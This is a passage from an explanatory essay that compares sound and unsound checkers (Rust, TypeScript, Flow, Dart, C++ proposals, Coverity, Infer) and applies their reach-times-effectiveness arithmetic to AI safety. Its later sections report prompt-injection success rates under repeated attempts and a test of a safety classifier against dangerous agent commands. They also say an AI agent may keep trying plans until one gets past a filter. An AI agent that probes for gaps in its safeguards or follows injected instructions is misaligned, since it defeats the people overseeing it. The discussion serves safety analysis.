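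Rust therefore rules out memory errors only if the `unsafe` code and the checker are both correct. Sim and colleagues found mistakes in the checker, but the `unsafe` code seems to be the greater danger. In a presentation, Lean (2026) attributes about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software to it. Programmers usually write the rules for using such code safely only as comments, which the checker ignores.

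### Android's vulnerabilities

Google has published the best-known figures on what Rust achieves in practice. In 2025, memory errors made up less than 20% of vulnerabilities in its Android operating system for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). Their share had already fallen from 76% to 24% over the previous six years, according to *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%*. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because people found more vulnerabilities of other kinds.

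Rust was only one of several changes. The figures also cover code in Java and Kotlin, which also prevent most memory errors. Because Google focused on using safer languages for new code, the remaining C and C++ code was getting older, and developers had time to find and fix its bugs. Any improvement in how Google tested that code would also have contributed to the fall.

Google (2025) reports that Rust code in Android has 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than C and C++ code. Google counted one potential vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in C and C++. Developers caught the one in Rust before release, according to *Rust in Android*.

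A rate based on one vulnerability is imprecise, because one observed case is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6 in the same amount of code. Even that average would be 1.1 per million lines, about 900 times fewer than in C and C++. Bias is a bigger concern than chance. Attackers and researchers have had longer to study the C and C++ code, and teams may have kept using those languages for the parts of Android where memory errors are hardest to avoid. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain most of the gap.

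A strict guarantee is more useful when it covers a larger share of the problems. Type checkers caught about 15% of the bugs in public JavaScript projects, and proving the protocol correct would have prevented about 2% of the bugs in the unverified distributed systems. Memory errors, by contrast, once made up three quarters of Android's vulnerabilities. Google now prevents more of them, so even a perfect guarantee against them could prevent less than a fifth of the vulnerabilities Android still has.

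The guarantee doesn't seem to slow Google's developers down. They withdrew Rust changes a quarter as often as other changes and spent 25% less time reviewing Rust code. However, teams choose which changes to write in Rust, so the language may not be the only cause of these differences.

### Marked and unmarked exceptions

When a strict guarantee works, the remaining failures are in the specification, the unverified code around the proved part, and the tools that check the proof. Testers can concentrate on those places. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that left out the proved code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

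Testers have to know the limits of a guarantee. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). When a program asked for one character from an impossibly distant position in a text, Lean's mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

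Lean displayed the usual marks of a correct proof. But Lean also has a command that lists the assumptions behind a theorem, and the list for this one included an extra assumption that the compiler was correct. Anyone who checked the list could see that the proof depended on something outside Lean's core. The bug behind the false Collatz disproof was in the core itself, which every Lean proof depends on, so a list of extra assumptions could not have revealed it.

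Rust's `unsafe` label is a marked exception of the same kind. A team can search for the word, count its uses, require a second reviewer for each use, or forbid it in most of a program. The label is only useful if programmers put it everywhere it belongs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports on a project to prove that the code supplied with Rust is free of memory errors. The project found no previously unknown memory vulnerabilities, but it found missing `unsafe` labels, which could let a programmer call a dangerous function without any warning.

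A marked exception can still cause failures. Some of Uber's null crashes occurred where programmers had overridden the checker, but the team could find each override in the code and reconsider it.

TypeScript's `any` is harder to track because it spreads to other values without the programmer writing the word again. A team that wanted to review every use of TypeScript's unsound rule for lists would have no keyword to search for, because a call that relies on it, such as `addCat(dogs)`, looks like any other function call.

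## Why programmers adopt checkers, and how loose ones become stricter

A checker can't prevent errors in a program if the developers don't run it. Companies that sell or use checkers have recorded why developers act on warnings or ignore them, and most of the reasons involve false alarms, timing and the effort of getting started.

### Selling an unsound bug finder

Coverity is a bug finder for C, C++ and other languages. University researchers built the first version and began selling it in 2002. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes what they learned from their customers. They had made the tool unsound on purpose, so that they could start with the easiest bugs and skip code, sometimes entire files, that was hard to analyse or caused many false alarms. By December 2009, about 700 customers had licensed the tool for a total of more than a billion lines of code.

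To win a customer, Coverity sent a salesperson and an engineer, who usually ran the tool in the morning and presented the results that afternoon, with no time to remove false alarms first. If the first three or so warnings were false, people tended to dismiss the tool. When more than about 30% of warnings were false, users began to ignore them all and labelled complicated real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false alarms in its established checks, and its developers typically chose to reduce false alarms rather than find more bugs.

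A correct warning could do the same damage if users didn't understand it. One programmer wrongly insisted that C allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Its developers could find these errors fairly easily but couldn't explain them to many users.

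Simple checks were easier to explain, and some found serious bugs. One of the best finds was this condition in the X Window System, which draws windows on many Unix computers:

```c
geteuid == 0
```

The programmer meant `geteuid() == 0`, which checks whether the program is running with the administrator's powers. Without the brackets, the program compares the function's location in memory with zero, and the two are never equal. The mistake let any user take full control of the computer. The check that found it was a quick exercise a Coverity engineer had written to get to know the tool.

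Customers rarely noticed the errors that Coverity missed, though some planted bugs to test the tool and many looked for a bug that had recently hurt them. Because buyers usually see every false alarm but hardly any missed errors, unsound tools may sell better even where a sounder one would prevent more harm. Coverity's sales therefore show that its trade-off was good for business, but not necessarily that it improved software. Bessey and colleagues also caution that they are drawing lessons from a single company.

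### The same warnings at a different time

Facebook learned how much timing matters from Infer, its bug finder for phone apps and server software. At first, the Infer team ran it every night on the whole Android app, read the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, but developers fixed almost none of the assigned problems (Distefano and colleagues, 2019, *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*).

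The team then had Infer comment on each change while other programmers were reviewing it. The analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same, but developers now fixed more than 70% of the problems. (An earlier post by Facebook put the share at around 80%.)

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A programmer who receives a warning about old code has to stop their current work and recall how that code works, whereas one whose change is under review is already thinking about the code. A warning about a new change also reaches the person who caused the problem, but the person responsible for an old problem may have left the company.

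The comparison was not a controlled experiment. The nightly list included problems in code already in use, while the review comments covered only new problems. Developers have good reason to leave old code alone, since changing it can break something that works, so part of the difference may come from the age of the bugs. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is far larger than any improvement in the analysis was likely to produce.

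Timing also led Facebook to give up a strict guarantee. In 2016, the Infer team was building a tool to prove that programs contain no data races. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same data at once and at least one changes it. Ten months into the project, Android engineers asked for help because they were about to let parts of the app run at the same time, which could introduce races into hundreds of classes. The proof tool was still a year from release, so the team quickly built one that looked for likely races without proving their absence. It needed no annotations, and developers fixed more than 2,500 of the races it reported in the year to March 2018.

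During that year, Facebook observed only three races in its Android code that the tool had missed, all caused by bugs in the tool itself. This is limited evidence, because races are hard to reproduce and some may have gone unnoticed. But the engineers got the tool while they were rewriting the app, and a proof that arrived a year later would have been of little use to them.

How many false alarms people tolerate depends on who they are and how much harm a missed error could do. Facebook built another tool, Zoncolan, to find security flaws in more than 100 million lines of Hack, its gradually typed version of PHP. Security engineers see all of Zoncolan's warnings. Only about a third of its warning categories are active during code review, and only the most reliable of those send comments directly to ordinary developers. Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected,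 more than either manual reviews or rewards for outside researchers. Facebook knew of about 11 flaws that Zoncolan should have caught but missed.

### How many false alarms people accept

Google sets a lower limit on false alarms than Coverity does. In a 2018 account of its tools, Sadowski and colleagues explain that a check may comment on code under review only if developers ignore fewer than 10% of its warnings. A correct warning counts as a false alarm if the developer ignores it. Checks that can stop a program from compiling should never reject correct code. Distefano and colleagues note that most of Google's widely used checks are simpler than Facebook's.

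Google had tried a list of warnings too. In 2009, hundreds of its engineers spent a week going through the results of FindBugs, a bug finder for Java. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but developers fixed only 16%. Haldar's *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world* summarizes a study at Google that helps explain why they fixed so few. Very few of the bugs a checker found were serious or caused trouble in released software, because reviews, tests and trial releases had already caught most of the dangerous ones. The main benefit of such a tool was finding some bugs earlier.

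In Christakis and Bird's 2016 survey of 375 developers at Microsoft, 90% said they would accept a tool if 5% of its warnings were false. About half would accept one if 15% were false, and only about a quarter would at 20%. These are stated preferences, and developers may tolerate more false warnings from a tool that has just caught a serious bug. The developers' most common complaint was that the wrong checks were on by default, which a tool's designers can change without improving the analysis.

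These limits don't rule out soundness, because a sound checker can stay below 10% if its rules suit the code people write, as Rust's apparently do for programmers who start in Rust.

### Did unsoundness win TypeScript its users?

People usually cite TypeScript as evidence that giving up soundness wins users. Anders Hejlsberg, its lead designer, started the project because JavaScript gave little help to teams working on millions of lines of code. In GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era* (2025), he recalls hoping that perhaps a quarter of JavaScript programmers would adopt it. In August 2025, TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub. The table gives figures from GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2025).

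| | TypeScript | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors, August 2025 | 2.6 million | 2.6 million | 2.15 million |
| Growth in contributors over one year | 67% | 49% | 25% |
| New projects, September 2024 to August 2025 | 5.4 million | 9.3 million | 9.3 million |

TypeScript led Python by only about 42,000 contributors, or 1.6%. Its growth is more striking, since the same figures imply that it was third of the three a year earlier. It was still well behind the other two in the number of new projects. TIOBE's index, which relies on search engines instead, still had Python first in November 2026, according to *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026).

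TypeScript has an unsound type checker and became extremely popular. It is harder to establish whether unsoundness made it popular, because TypeScript had several other advantages.

The first was compatibility with existing JavaScript. This depended partly on unsoundness, since Safe TypeScript's sound rules rejected a good deal of working code. But compatibility did not require every unsound rule, because the designers could have let programmers explicitly bypass sound rules, as Rust does with `unsafe`.

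TypeScript also helps people write code, because editors use its types to suggest the next word and to find every place that uses a function. Programmers get this benefit from the first day, before the checker has prevented a bug. Microsoft includes TypeScript support in its own editor, Visual Studio Code, which is one of the most popular.

Defaults have also helped TypeScript spread. Most programmers start from a framework, a ready-made base for an application, and GitHub reports that nearly every major framework for web pages now sets up new projects in TypeScript by default. Some of those 2.6 million people may never have compared TypeScript with an alternative. Framework developers did choose it, though, so defaults explain how TypeScript spread more than why it was attractive in the first place.

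GitHub gives AI tools much of the credit. Its 2025 report argues that types make AI-written code more reliable, and a summary in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) describes AI as settling the debate between typed and untyped languages. Microsoft has an interest in this account because it owns GitHub, develops TypeScript and sells AI coding tools. GitHub describes the link between AI tools and language choice as a correlation.

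AI can also explain only part of TypeScript's popularity, because the language already had millions of users in 2022, when few programmers used AI tools. Agents, which write whole changes on their own, contributed little to the 2025 ranking. GitHub's agent opened slightly more than a million pull requests (proposed changes) between May and September of that year, while developers merged about 43 million every month. Tools that suggest code as people type were much more common, and nearly 80% of new GitHub users tried Copilot, the company's AI assistant, in their first week. These tools may have encouraged some people to use TypeScript, but Python, which doesn't require types, grew by 49% in the same year, helped by its central place in AI research.

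AI could affect the adoption of checkers far more from now on. Agents drafted more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). The true share is probably higher, because GitHub counts only agents it can detect. Limits on false alarms, such as Google's 10%, reflect people's patience. An agent can rewrite a harmless line in seconds to satisfy a strict checker, so false alarms may become a weaker reason to give up soundness, though nobody seems to have measured this yet.

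### The decline of Flow

Flow, which Facebook released in 2014 as a rival to the two-year-old TypeScript, offers a rough test of how much soundness matters, because its designers aimed for soundness. Like TypeScript, it lets a team convert one file at a time and has a type called `any`, but it rejects a list of dogs where a function requires a changeable list of animals.

Both had prominent users for several years. In 2019, the developers of Jest and Yarn, two popular JavaScript tools with roots at Facebook, moved their code from Flow to TypeScript. In 2021, the Flow team announced it would focus on Facebook's own needs. Flow still checks a very large amount of code inside the company, but few new projects elsewhere use it.

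This fits the claim that strictness drives users away, and Flow's rule for lists must have annoyed some people, but Flow also had far fewer descriptions of outside libraries than TypeScript, weaker editor support and a team that had to put its employer's needs first. These problems made each other worse. With fewer users, Flow had fewer volunteers to describe libraries, which gave programmers who needed those libraries another reason to leave. Bessey and colleagues saw a similar effect at Coverity. After one customer laid off 110 people, some of them recommended the tool to their next employers, which led to four sales. Once TypeScript was ahead, it would probably have stayed ahead even if the two checkers had been equally strict.

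Flow never achieved soundness in practice, and it caught almost the same bugs as TypeScript in the study of 400 old JavaScript bugs. The two differed in so many other ways that this one comparison can't show how many users a checker loses by being sound. It suggests, though, that aiming for soundness didn't give Flow a large enough advantage to make up for the other differences.

### Why users resist stricter versions

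A loose checker can become stricter after people adopt it, but existing users don't always welcome the change. Bessey and colleagues describe a company where Coverity had found about 2,400 errors. The company gradually fixed about half of them, then installed a new version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, because the tool seemed to have undone his team's work and because the earlier version had missed so many errors. Some customers refused to upgrade at all. Coverity tried to keep changes in the set of reported bugs below 5% per version, so it rejected some better methods of analysis.

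One way to avoid such conflicts is to exempt old code. When Coverity found more than about 1,000 bugs in a program, companies typically recorded them, left them alone and fixed only new ones. Several companies arrived at this practice independently. Infer similarly reports only problems that a change introduces. For checks that stop a program from compiling, Google's engineers instead repair every existing violation in the company's code before turning the check on. This works because they can search and edit nearly all of that code themselves.

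### How Dart became sound

Dart's type checking has tightened more than that of any other language in this comparison. When Google introduced Dart in 2011, types were optional and had no effect on how a finished program ran. By 2016, Mezzetti and colleagues had listed ten deliberate holes in its checker. Dart 2, released in 2018, replaced this system with a sound one that every program had to use.

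Type inference made the change tolerable because programmers could keep leaving out types without losing the protection. For example, the new checker works out the type of `x` in `var x = 5`. Dart still lets a program pass a list of dogs as a list of animals, but it now tests each item added to the list at run time, as Java and C# do with arrays. Google could add this test because it also writes the software that runs Dart programs. Dart's soundness therefore guarantees that no variable ever holds a value of the wrong type, but a program the checker approves can still stop when it fails a run-time test.

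Null errors were outside the guarantee until 2021, when version 2.12 introduced null safety. A variable declared as `String` could no longer be null, and programmers had to write `String?` to allow it:

```dart
String? nickname;
print(nickname.length);
```

The old checker accepted the second line, which crashes when there is no nickname. The new checker rejects that line until the programmer adds a test for null.

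Google let Dart developers convert one library at a time and recommended starting with libraries that did not depend on unconverted ones. A migration tool inferred from the existing code which variables could be null, and programmers could correct its suggestions. A program that mixed converted and unconverted libraries still ran, but without the full guarantee, because a null could enter from an unconverted library. Dart's term for this was unsound null safety. The sound version applied automatically once every library in the program was converted.

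By the end of 2022, nearly all of the 1,000 most popular Dart libraries supported null safety. Dart 3 removed the unsound mode in May 2023, and libraries that nobody had converted stopped working. Google could do this because most active developers had already switched to null safety. Dart also had far less old code than JavaScript, and Google alone controlled the language, its compiler and the site where people publish libraries.

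Dart has grown despite having a sound type checker. It entered the top 20 of TIOBE's index for the first time in November 2026, and *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* attributes this to the success of Flutter, Google's framework for phone apps, which uses Dart. As with TypeScript, a framework probably brought in more programmers than any property of the type checker did.

### TypeScript's strict default

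TypeScript has tightened through options. Version 2.0 let programmers turn on the null checks in 2016, and a setting called `strict` later combined them with several others. Here is one effect of that setting:

```ts
function shout(text) { return text.toUpperCase(); }
shout(42);
```

Without it, the checker labels `text` as `any` because the programmer has not declared a type, so the program passes and then crashes. With it, the checker reports an error on the first line and requires a type.

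For years, programmers had to choose the strict setting, although TypeScript's command for starting a new project turned it on for them. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 6.0* (2026) made it the default in March 2026. Microsoft's stated reason was that programmers increasingly want stricter types and that most new projects already used the setting. The company was largely confirming a choice its users had made. A project that isn't ready can return to the old rules with one line in its settings file:

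```json
{ "compilerOptions": { "strict": false } }
```

Microsoft also pointed developers to an experimental migration tool, but the changes it describes concern where a project keeps its files. No tool can fully automate the harder part of migrating, because developers have to decide whether a value that might be null should ever be null.

The new default matters most to people who never look at their settings, and it changes nothing for teams that already used the strict setting. Without the null checks, TypeScript would miss more than a third of the old JavaScript bugs that it could catch with them.

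TypeScript is still unsound under the strict setting. The checker accepts code that adds the cat to the list of dogs, and programmers can write `any`. Microsoft can't fix the problem with lists by adding run-time checks, as Google did, because it doesn't control all the browsers. Microsoft made TypeScript stricter where most users had already accepted the stricter rule, but didn't add rules that would force them to rewrite working code.

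### Two plans for C++

C++ has more old code than Dart ever had, and no single company controls the language. After government agencies and large companies began to recommend languages that prevent memory errors, C++ programmers proposed two main plans.

Sean Baxter's 2024 Safe C++ proposal would have let programmers mark a function as `safe`, and the compiler would have applied ownership and borrowing rules like Rust's to it. The guarantee would have been strict inside such functions, but they would have needed a new standard library, and existing code would have gained nothing until someone rewrote it.

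Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, and his allies preferred "profiles", which are sets of rules that a programmer switches on for ordinary C++ code. One profile might forbid dangerous conversions between types, and another might add checks for attempts to access positions beyond the end of an array. A team could adopt profiles one at a time, much as TypeScript users adopted its strict options.

The dispute turned on how much a compiler can learn from existing code. Consider this declaration:

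```cpp
const int& larger(const int& a, const int& b);
```

The function returns a reference, which gives the location of a number stored elsewhere. To prevent anyone from using the reference after that number is gone, a checker must determine whether the reference is to `a`, `b` or something else. Rust makes programmers state this when it isn't obvious, but C++ declarations leave it out. Baxter argued that profiles would therefore either miss many errors or reject a lot of correct code. Supporters of profiles answered that Safe C++ amounted to a second language inside the first, and that a modest improvement to billions of existing lines would prevent more harm.

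At a November 2024 meeting, members of the standards committee's safety group said which approach they wanted to prioritize. About twice as many chose profiles as chose Safe C++, and others wanted to pursue both. The committee never formally voted Safe C++ down, but Baxter later stopped work on it. Profiles were not ready either, and in February 2025 the committee decided to develop them in a separate document instead of adding them to C++26, the next version of the language.

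At the same meeting, the committee accepted something much smaller for C++26: a "hardened" version of the standard library. It adds tests to common operations, such as reading an item from a list:

```cpp
std::vector<int> scores = {10, 20, 30};
int x = scores[7];
```

Ordinary C++ reads whatever happens to be in memory at that place. The hardened library stops the program.

Google had already turned on such tests across hundreds of millions of lines of C++. In November 2024, its engineers reported that the tests slowed programs by an average of 0.3%, after compiler improvements had removed many unnecessary ones. The tests exposed more than 1,000 bugs, and the measured rate of crashes caused by invalid memory access in everyday use fell by 30%. The engineers expected the tests to prevent between 1,000 and 2,000 new bugs a year.

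Programmers only had to fix the bugs that the tests revealed, without adding annotations or learning new rules, so Google could protect old code without rewriting it. The tests don't cover code that uses memory addresses directly instead of the library's lists, and they don't prevent a program from using memory it has already freed. Preventing the use of freed memory requires information about references that C++ declarations lack, and the committee has not agreed on how to ask programmers for it.

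## When partial coverage prevents more harm than full coverage

Google's run-time checks for C++ protect far more existing code than Safe C++ would have, but against fewer kinds of error. Simple arithmetic shows when the broader but weaker protection prevents more harm, and what would make the narrower, stronger protection better.

### Failures that happen by chance

Suppose that 5% of developers use a strict guarantee whose scope includes 30% of failures. (The numbers in this and later examples that begin with "suppose" are illustrative.) The guarantee catches every failure within its scope, so it prevents 5% × 30% × 100% = 1.5% of all failures.

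Now suppose that a leaky guarantee stops 15% of all failures in the programs that use it, about the share of old JavaScript bugs that type checkers caught. If 80% of developers use it, it prevents 80% × 15% = 12% of all failures. For the strict guarantee to prevent as many, 40% of developers would have to use it.

The strict guarantee prevents twice as much harm per user, but the partial one has sixteen times as many users. If a checker already catches half of the errors within its scope, catching the rest can at most double its benefit. Losing more than half of its users would outweigh that gain.

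Public-health researchers use the same multiplication. *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction* describes how health facilities in Zambia adopted a garment that slows severe bleeding, and defines an impact score as reach times effectiveness. In the study, 88% of facilities used the garment and 97% of uses were clinically appropriate, which gives a score of about 85%. The score doesn't measure how many lives the garment saved, because its effectiveness figure is based on appropriate use.

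*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that even a proof of safety can fail to prevent a catastrophe. The proof's formal definition of safety may be too narrow (low scope in the formula), or developers may not use the provably safe system because it performs worse than its competitors (low uptake).

### Failures that someone looks for

Programmers don't add cats to lists of dogs because the checker will miss it. An attacker, however, looks for such gaps and can try again after each failure. Suppose that a filter stops 99% of attacks and that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

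1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 500 attempts, it is more than 99%.

Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 2025 test in which attackers got past an AI model 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 100 would have been 99%. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the tests suggest. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, warns that 6,000 failed attacks don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach will also fail.

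A strict guarantee stops every attempt within its scope, so an attacker has to look outside it. If the guarantee blocks 30% of the ways into a system, an attacker who can use any of the others may only be delayed. A guarantee is much more useful if it rules out a whole kind of harm. In the earlier example of an AI system that answers a company's mail, engineers could prove that the software never attaches a confidential file, but an attacker might then persuade the system to copy the file's text into a reply. If the software instead prevents any system that has read a confidential file from sending mail, it blocks both the attachment and the copied text.

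Attackers can also move to unprotected targets. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) describes the introduction of a lock that stops a thief from steering a parked car. West Germany required it on all cars, old and new, by mid-1962, and thieves took 20% fewer motor vehicles in 1963 than in 1960. British manufacturers agreed to fit the lock only to new cars, starting in 1970. New cars' share of thefts in the study's sample fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the risk to older cars nearly doubled and thefts nationwide rose by 42%.

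The locks can't explain why total thefts rose, so car theft must have been growing for other reasons. But judging the locks by how rarely thieves took new cars would have greatly overestimated how many thefts they prevented. In 1973, only 37% of cars in London had them, which left thieves plenty of other cars to steal.

British car theft grew much more slowly in the 1980s, when most cars had locks. Thefts from inside cars, which the locks did not cover, doubled over the decade. Webb suggests that some thieves may have switched to stealing from inside cars, but also that victims reported more thefts and that car stereos had become more tempting.

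### When one failure is enough

Adding up harms is misleading if a single failure anywhere would be a catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 developers each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A guarantee that halves the risk for 80% of developers leaves an overall risk of about 45%, compared with about 61% for one that removes the whole risk for 5% of them.

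Wide coverage still does better, but a 45% chance of catastrophe is hardly safe. Even if 80% of the developers adopted a perfect guarantee, the other 200 would leave an 18% risk. To bring the total risk down to 1%, all 1,000 developers would have to cut their own risk to about a hundredth of its original level.

This calculation also depends on the developers failing independently. If they all used the same AI model and could only fail together, the chance of a catastrophe would be 0.1%, but it would involve all of their systems.

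A few developers may carry most of the risk. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 each have a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 990 have a 0.005% chance each. The total risk is again about 63%, but now it matters a great deal which developers adopt the guarantee.

| Guarantee | Total risk if all developers are equally risky | If ten carry most of the risk and adopt it | If ten carry most of the risk and do not adopt it |
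|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all risk for 50 developers | 61% | 5% | 63% |
| Halves the risk for 800 developers | 45% | 39% | 62% |

A strict guarantee with very few users can therefore prevent most of the harm if they are the right users and its scope is wide. If it covered only 30% of the risk for the same 50 developers, including the ten, the total would still be about 50%. Halving the risk for 800 developers would then be better.

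The riskiest developers may not adopt safety methods voluntarily. Dung and Mai expect private AI companies to avoid methods that make their systems much less capable, because the companies could fall behind their competitors, but think publicly funded projects would be better placed to accept that loss. A government might find it easier to impose a burdensome rule on ten companies than on a thousand.

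### Several leaky safeguards at once

Developers can combine imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together in one case out of ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than using one safeguard.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested how independent such failures are. Students at two universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random cases. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 that independence would predict.

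About half of the 45 faults appeared in at least two versions. In one case, the program had to check whether three points lie on a line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. The researchers did not establish why so many faults were shared. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone, or compilers and tests may have caught more of the mistakes that only one programmer made.

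A second version would still have helped a great deal. By Knight and Leveson's published counts, an average version failed in about 700 of the million cases, while an average pair failed together in about 13. With independent failures, that figure would have been less than 1.

The idea of running several versions of a program has become popular again because AI models can write them cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But AI models make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. This may be partly because weak models got an equal vote. Better models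 may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

People and AI filters may miss many of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid programmers used the company's programming agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Each programmer received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The programmers rejected it in 143 cases, while an AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Of the 116 that the classifier missed, people caught only 6, compared with about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Adding human review would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The programmers were working in a test environment, though,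 and might have been more careful with their own files.

Safeguards cheap enough for everyone to adopt may be especially likely to share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI models behave well against seven conditions in which they might fail. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI model, or the judgements of a weaker supervisor. These three share almost all of their weaknesses. For instance, all three may fail if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. The two most expensive methods avoid most of these weaknesses.

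A more affordable option combines debate between AI systems before a human judge with adjusting the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Together, these methods cover almost all seven conditions, although nobody has shown that debate works in practice for the most capable models. The whole comparison rests on theoretical arguments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

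### Users who feel protected

People may take less care once they feel protected, an effect known as risk compensation. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety standards had achieved nothing overall because drivers of safer cars drove more dangerously. Later research proved his results wrong, according to *Give PrEP a chance*, but risk compensation has some support in other settings.

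Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* that people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average when American states and counties ordered them to wear masks. The researchers could not tell whether this outweighed the protection from the masks. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this offset the protection only partly, if at all. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier analyses, concluded that the protection from helmets probably outweighs any change in behaviour.

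None of these studies concerned programmers. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a review by Hedlund found that compensation depends on how visible a safety measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour and how much control they have. Programmers could well compensate for a type checker by testing less, because they see its messages all day, would like to spend less time testing and can usually decide how much they test.

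Even a little risk compensation can undo much of a weak guarantee's benefit. Suppose that users of the leaky guarantee, which stops 15% of failures, become careless and cause 10% more failures of every kind. They then have 0.85 × 1.10 = 0.935 times as many failures as before, so the reduction shrinks from 15% to 6.5%. At 80% uptake, the total benefit falls from 12% to about 5%. If users caused 18% more failures, the benefit would disappear. A strict guarantee is less vulnerable because it still stops extra mistakes within its scope, so a Rust programmer who becomes careless about borrowing mostly gets more compiler errors.

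The benefit shrinks further if people without the safeguard also become less careful. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* reports this from models of programmes offering circumcision, which lowers men's risk of HIV infection. Extra risk-taking by circumcised men and their partners had only a small effect on the overall benefit, but extra risk-taking by the whole population reduced it substantially. In the programming example, if developers who don't use the leaky guarantee also caused 10% more failures, its total benefit would fall to about 3%.

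A new safeguard may also replace a better one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every command. Few people seem to review commands that carefully. The paid programmers in the test stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Outside the test, a quarter of the agent's interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

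Companies can respond to safety rules in ways that defeat them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and the two bargain over the revenue. In the model, a weak safety standard can make the product less safe than it would be with no rules, while suitable standards for both companies make it safer and more capable. This shows that both outcomes are possible, but not how often they happen.

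*AI Safety* (2024) extends this worry with the example of a climber who is going to fall. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher, so she falls further. If a safeguard only delays an AI failure until the system is more powerful, it could make the result worse. For example, if it halves the chance of a failure but makes the failure three times as harmful, the expected harm rises by half. The argument is much weaker if developers can use the delay to find a better safeguard, or if they would have built the more powerful system anyway.

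### Ordinary bugs and AI failures

Most ordinary bugs fit the simple formula well because they arise by chance, their harms roughly add up, and no single bug is catastrophic for everyone. A widely used but unsound checker like TypeScript's can therefore prevent more of them than a sound checker with few users. But attackers look for security flaws, which makes Rust's strict guarantee more valuable than a count of bugs would suggest.

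Many AI failures also resemble ordinary bugs, such as a wrong date in a summary or a mistake in a program. Widely used safeguards suit these failures even if they miss some, although one model's mistake may affect millions of people. Such safeguards are less suited to stopping someone who tries to misuse a model or trick an agent, because that person can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

An AI agent can also search for gaps in a filter without an attacker. If the filter blocks its first plan, the agent may try others until one gets through. Anthropic limits this by handing decisions back to the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If each harmful attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, a limit of 20 attempts keeps the chance of at least one success to about 18%, compared with 63% for 100 attempts.

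People disagree about whether a single AI failure could be catastrophic. If it could, the risk may be concentrated in the few companies that train the most capable models, and only those companies would need to adopt a strict guarantee. That stops being true once a company publishes such a model for anyone to download, because every user can then remove the safeguards.

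## Proofs and certificates for AI systems

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", an approach in which developers prove mathematically that an AI system is safe before relying on it. Nobody has yet done this for a general-purpose AI model. Existing strict guarantees cover much narrower claims, for example that a slight change to a photograph will not change the label a neural network gives it.

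### World model, specification and verifier
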